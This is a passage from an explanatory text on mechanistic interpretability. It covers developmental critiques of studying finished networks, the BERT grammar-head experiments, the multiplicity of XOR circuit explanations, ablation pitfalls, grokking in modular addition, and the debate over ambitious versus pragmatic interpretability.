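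Sparse coding and the experiments of Ingrosso and Goldt explain why small, local filters suit natural images. For later features such as curve detectors, there is only a plausible explanation. The outlines of objects are mostly smooth, so edges often continue into other edges at nearly the same angle, and a neuron that adds them up along an arc should help a network recognize clocks, cups and wheels. That would explain why curve detectors are useful, but it doesn't show whether the early curve detectors in 3a have to form before those in 3b can start, or whether all ten orientations appear together.

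Researchers could study curve detectors with experiments like those on induction heads. They could give a network finished line detectors at the start of training and see how much sooner curve detectors form. They could also train a network on images that contain only straight edges and check whether curve detectors still form.

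## What does a description of a finished network leave unexplained?

Researchers described the ten curve detectors in great detail without knowing how they formed. Some researchers consider this a flaw in the description itself, rather than a gap for later work to fill, because anyone who doesn't know how a part formed may misjudge what it is for.

### An argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made this case in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The essay begins by describing how Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg was an honour for the nesting bird, which fed the chick as a holy guest. They had observed the feeding correctly, but without knowing how cuckoos evolved, they couldn't tell that the cuckoo was tricking the host. Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" to describe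 methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how training led to it.

A pattern in a finished network may be a leftover that has lost its original use, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use, which is how Saphra describes junk DNA. It may also have mattered only early in training, as a basis for something else. For example, one theory holds that networks must memorise their inputs before they can learn a more compact representation, although the memorised details don't help with new data. Parts of a network can also compete, much as an animal with a keen sense of smell may rely less on its eyes.

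When a team including Saphra trained the same text classifier many times from different random seeds, the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new text differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in its cluster, but the models in the worse cluster might only have needed more training to reach the better one. The finished models fitted both explanations. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others did move to the better cluster.

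In the essay, Saphra proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis on several training checkpoints. Saphra accepts that some claims can be made without studying how the network developed during training, such as the claim that a neuron fires when a certain property is present. All four claims about the curve neuron 3b:379 are of this kind, so the argument does not undermine them. It does cast doubt on the inference from "this neuron detects curves" to "the network has this neuron because it needs to detect curves".

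In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gave the example of image neurons that fire for a single category. Experiments by Leavitt and Morcos showed that networks can do just as well or better with less selective neurons, even though the selective ones look essential.

### How a thing works and how it came about

Biologists have long used a similar distinction. In 1961, Ernst Mayr separated proximate causes, such as an animal's physiology, from ultimate causes, such as natural selection. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues explain in *More on how and why* that Mayr held that proximate causes answer "how" questions, ultimate causes answer "why" questions, and the two do not compete. A bird may sing because its hormone levels rise in spring, and also because singing helped its ancestors find mates.

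Training does not fit neatly on either side of Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Saphra compares it to evolution, but it also resembles the growth of a single animal, which Mayr's scheme counts among the proximate causes (Brown 2020, *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*). Laland and colleagues still find the distinction useful, but write that it led many biologists to think development had no bearing on evolutionary questions.

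Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour, from 1963, fit networks better because they treat development separately. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to AI systems. For a curve detector, they might look like this:

| Question | For a curve detector |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which weights make the neuron fire at a curve? |
| Development | When does it appear in training, and what has to form first? |
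| Function | What does the network do better because it has the neuron? |
| Evolution | Which incentives led engineers to build networks of this kind? |

Mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on the first question. A correct answer to it stays correct even if nobody can answer the other three. Saphra's criticism therefore applies when researchers find a mechanism and then infer its function or history without testing that inference.

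### Changing how BERT learns grammar

BERT is an older language model that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads seem to specialise in grammar. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" while another links it to the verb "builds". Earlier researchers had shown that these heads' attention predicts grammatical links, and that removing these heads from a finished model does more damage than removing others.

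In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) considered this weak evidence that BERT needs the pattern to handle grammar. They also found that among models trained from different seeds, those with more of the pattern were no better at language.

They therefore followed the pattern through training. BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this period. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at a grammar test in which it has to prefer the correct sentence in a pair.

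The order of events suggests that the pattern helps BERT to learn grammar. To rule out a common cause, the researchers changed the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of the highest attention weights between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. The models' scores were measured after 100,000 steps and averaged over three seeds. The general language score comes from a set of tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

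| Treatment of the pattern | Loss (lower is better) | General language score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty in place throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. So the pattern is not just a leftover or side effect. Its lack of correlation with ability across seeds may mean only that every normal model has enough of it. However, the penalty discourages every head from attending to grammatically linked words, which are often the most informative ones, so part of the damage may come from losing that information rather than from losing specialised heads.

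The other rows show effects that nobody could have found by studying a finished BERT. Rewarding the pattern throughout did not improve the grammar score and made everything else worse. Penalising it caused a different drop in the loss at around 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model began to use another strategy that the pattern normally crowds out. A short penalty at the start seemed to give the model the benefits of both strategies, and the pattern then formed earlier and more strongly. If the penalty lasted much longer, the pattern never fully developed, even after the researchers removed the penalty. The models were worst when the researchers removed it while the other strategy was becoming established.

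The benefit of the short penalty was small. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which makes the benefit look larger, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The evidence that BERT needs the pattern to learn grammar normally is stronger. Critics of work on finished models therefore can't easily use the experiment as an example, since it confirmed the importance of the heads that such work had identified. The new findings were that these heads play a role in learning and that too much of the pattern is harmful.

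### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a researcher who only wants to know the mechanism may find that several descriptions fit the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

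They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still got every answer right. There were 85. For each, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. One neuron can often be read in more than one way, as in this invented example:

| Inputs | Activation | Counted as 1 if above 0.5 | Counted as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
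| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one, and both readings agree with its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If certain neurons carry an intermediate step of the algorithm, replacing their activations with those from a different input should change the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. The two algorithms they tested both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

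As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection, or run the same algorithm in different sets of neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it constrains a network very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models have to do far more than this, which should reduce the number of explanations, but their much larger number of parts should increase it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

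The experiment shows that when a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour, this is only weak evidence that the network works that way. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several may be equally simple, and a circuit with one more neuron isn't obviously wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out, or testing the explanation against several criteria at once.

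They also ask whether there has to be a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about finding a network's own explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that whether an explanation fits a network is well defined. Both positions can be right, since two explanations can fit the same network equally well.

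### What removing a part can hide

Researchers often use ablation to choose between explanations, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a network's output depends on two parts, A and B:

| Invented case | Output with both | Without A | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 5, and B adds 5 only if A is missing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A adds 5, and B always subtracts 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In the top row, A produces the entire output, but removing it changes nothing because B compensates. Something like this happened in GPT-2 medium and large, where other heads made up for missing induction heads. In the bottom row, A and B together contribute nothing, yet removing A alone spoils the output. Chen and colleagues describe how this can make a leftover part look essential. A part may lose its use during training after other parts have adapted to its presence, for example by cancelling what it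 adds, so removing it from the finished network damages the output.

Removing both parts gives the correct answer in each row, but the researcher has to know which parts belong together, because a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

Ablation can also remove the true cause along with the part under study. This is why researchers credited induction heads with few-shot learning that depends mainly on function-vector heads. The same thing can happen within a single neuron. Removing neuron 4e:55, labelled a cat detector, may make the network worse at recognizing cars because the neuron also responds to them.

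Changing the training, as in the BERT experiment, gives the rest of the network time to adapt, so the result doesn't depend on a sudden disturbance. But even if a network trained without a part performs well, a normally trained network may still depend on that part.

### Description often comes first

Defenders of work on finished networks can point out that scientists often describe things correctly long before they know how those things arose. Theodor Schwann, for example, was wrong about how cells form, but his other claims about them held up.

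*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who argues that researchers should document neurons and their activity first and only then ask what they might be for. He thinks that starting from familiar words such as "memory" ties researchers to intuitive ideas about the mind. High-low frequency detectors support his approach, since nobody would have known to look for them. The paper itself, though, recommends studying behaviour first, and quotes Horace Barlow's remark that a wing would baffle anyone who didn't know that birds fly.

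A stronger reply is that understanding a mechanism can help researchers find out how it developed. To follow a circuit through training, they have to know what to measure, and they may learn this only by analyzing the finished network.

### How a transformer adds on a circle

The best example of this is a 2023 study of modular addition, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

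The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the others, so it had memorised answers instead of learning to add. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda took apart its weights. The network turns each number into an angle, as in the clock example earlier. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the step size. The attention and MLP layers then combine two numbers using the standard identities

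cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this sum with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. But a single k isn't enough. With k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, since 8 steps of that size come within a hair of a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k. If all five count equally, the totals are:

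| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| Too high by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The evidence indicates that the proposed mechanism is both sufficient and necessary, a stricter standard than the XOR circuits had to meet. A sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When the researchers deleted all the other frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the directions in the MLP layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

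### Three phases behind one jump

Nanda and colleagues then used the mechanism to define two new measures for studying earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the circuit for addition starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove only those five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

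| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The circuit had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before the network's accuracy jumped. Chughtai and colleagues explain in their summary of the work that the jump came late because the memorised answers interfered on unseen pairs. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a score of 3, but leftovers from memorisation give some wrong answer a score of 4, so the network gets it wrong. Once the 4 has shrunk to 2, the network gets it right, although the circuit has not changed.

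The shrinking comes from weight decay, a common training rule that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, weight decay pushes the network towards the circuit. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never switched from memorisation to the circuit.

Here, the description of the finished network explained how it developed. Accuracy and ordinary loss showed no progress between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and nobody would have thought to track these five frequencies without first finding them in the finished network.

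### Where the frequencies come from

The mechanism doesn't explain why training produces waves, or why the waves have particular frequencies. Two studies from 2026 address these questions in simpler networks without attention.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each neuron in a network that adds modulo 23 ends up with a single frequency. The neuron's random starting weights contain all the frequencies, which then compete in a process the paper compares to a lottery. The paper proves that the winner is the frequency that starts out strongest and whose waves in the input and output weights are best aligned.

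Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis breaks the weights into waves from the start, so it relies on already knowing the answer. They start from the training data instead. When the task is addition, raising the first number by 1 shifts every answer by one place. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such a shift, so gradient descent acts on each frequency separately while the weights are small.

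Their equations also show why only some neurons grow. For one neuron and one frequency, there are three strengths: the response to the first number, the response to the second, and the effect on the output. If these are aligned and all equal to s, the equations reduce to

rate of change of s = Cs² − λs

Here C depends on the data and λ is the amount of weight decay. The strength s grows only if it is greater than λ/C. If C is 1 and λ is 0.1, a wave that starts at a strength of 0.2 grows and one that starts at 0.05 dies out.

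Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold. Wang and colleagues varied its strength, λ, after giving 10% of the training pairs random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training pairs and got none of the unseen pairs right. With a λ of 0.0001, it learned the random labels and also solved the unseen pairs. At 0.0005 it did not learn the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn at all. They also applied their method to XOR and found the frequency that the method had predicted.

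These theories don't explain why the transformer used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks without attention learn all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers learn far fewer. It also notes that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

Knowing which patterns the data favours can also help correct a mistaken description. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, and researchers suspected a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent messiness came from the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 4 is 3⁴ and 1 is 3⁶. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. When researchers order the numbers by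 exponent, the network's weights contain only a few frequencies, as they do in networks that learn addition.

### Predicting what a network will learn next

Someone who understands a finished network can often predict what it will do with new inputs. For example, the mechanism for addition covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers. It is much harder to predict what a network will learn if training continues.

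At epoch 1,400, the addition network was memorising and made no use of the five frequencies. Even a perfect account of how it worked then would have described a lookup table. At epoch 9,000, a researcher could have seen from the restricted loss that a jump was coming, but calculating that loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the end of the same run. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will occur.

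The mechanism can still suggest how to change training. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the known use of waves and proposes networks that lack some of the freedom needed to memorise, and so should skip the long memorisation phase.

Researchers can predict roughly when induction heads will start to form in a language model, but they based the formula on measurements of when these heads formed in other models. The formula therefore doesn't help predict a part that nobody has seen before. Prediction is also difficult because, in the BERT experiment, the effect of a change in training depended on exactly when it happened. Saphra similarly said in the Quanta Magazine interview that small events early in training can send a model in a direction from which it can't recover. To study this, researchers need checkpoints from several runs of the same model, but companies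 rarely release checkpoints of large models, and even more rarely release them from more than one run.

### Is complete reverse engineering a sensible aim?

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defended the view that people can fully reverse-engineer artificial networks, with about as much effort as interpreting biological ones. It conceded that most of the progress had been on small models, while the leading models were growing much faster.

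Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called it an awkward time for the field. Success stories were multiplying, but researchers were used to reactions that ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Other researchers then called for a change of aim, known as pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field should turn away from ambitious reverse engineering and measure its progress on tasks that matter for safety.

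In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues also want to judge the field by its practical results. They argue that the field lacks suitable evaluation standards more than methods, and that an insight should count for more if it lets people make a concrete decision or intervention. Saphra is a co-author, so someone can hold this view and still be interested in how networks develop.

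*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post opposing the pragmatic turn, replies that the two goals don't coexist in practice. Looking inside a model takes extra work, it argues, but the results compete with those of simpler methods that treat the model as a black box. The work that survives is then whatever scored well, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Sparse autoencoders are at risk of being abandoned because they did no better than simple probes on tasks that their defenders consider the wrong test.

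Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six orientations in the field. Another is developmental interpretability, which studies how models learn.

Modular addition is the best evidence for the ambitious view, but it also shows how much work remains. The network had one layer and one task with an exact mathematical solution, yet the analysis took a lot of manual work, and researchers were still explaining how its frequencies arise three years later. A complete account of a large language model is not realistic with current methods. Complete accounts of small parts are realistic, and they can be useful on their own, as when restricted loss helped explain the jump. Whether such accounts add up to an understanding of a whole model depends partly on how strongly its parts interact, and nobody can judge that from the parts that were easiest to isolate.
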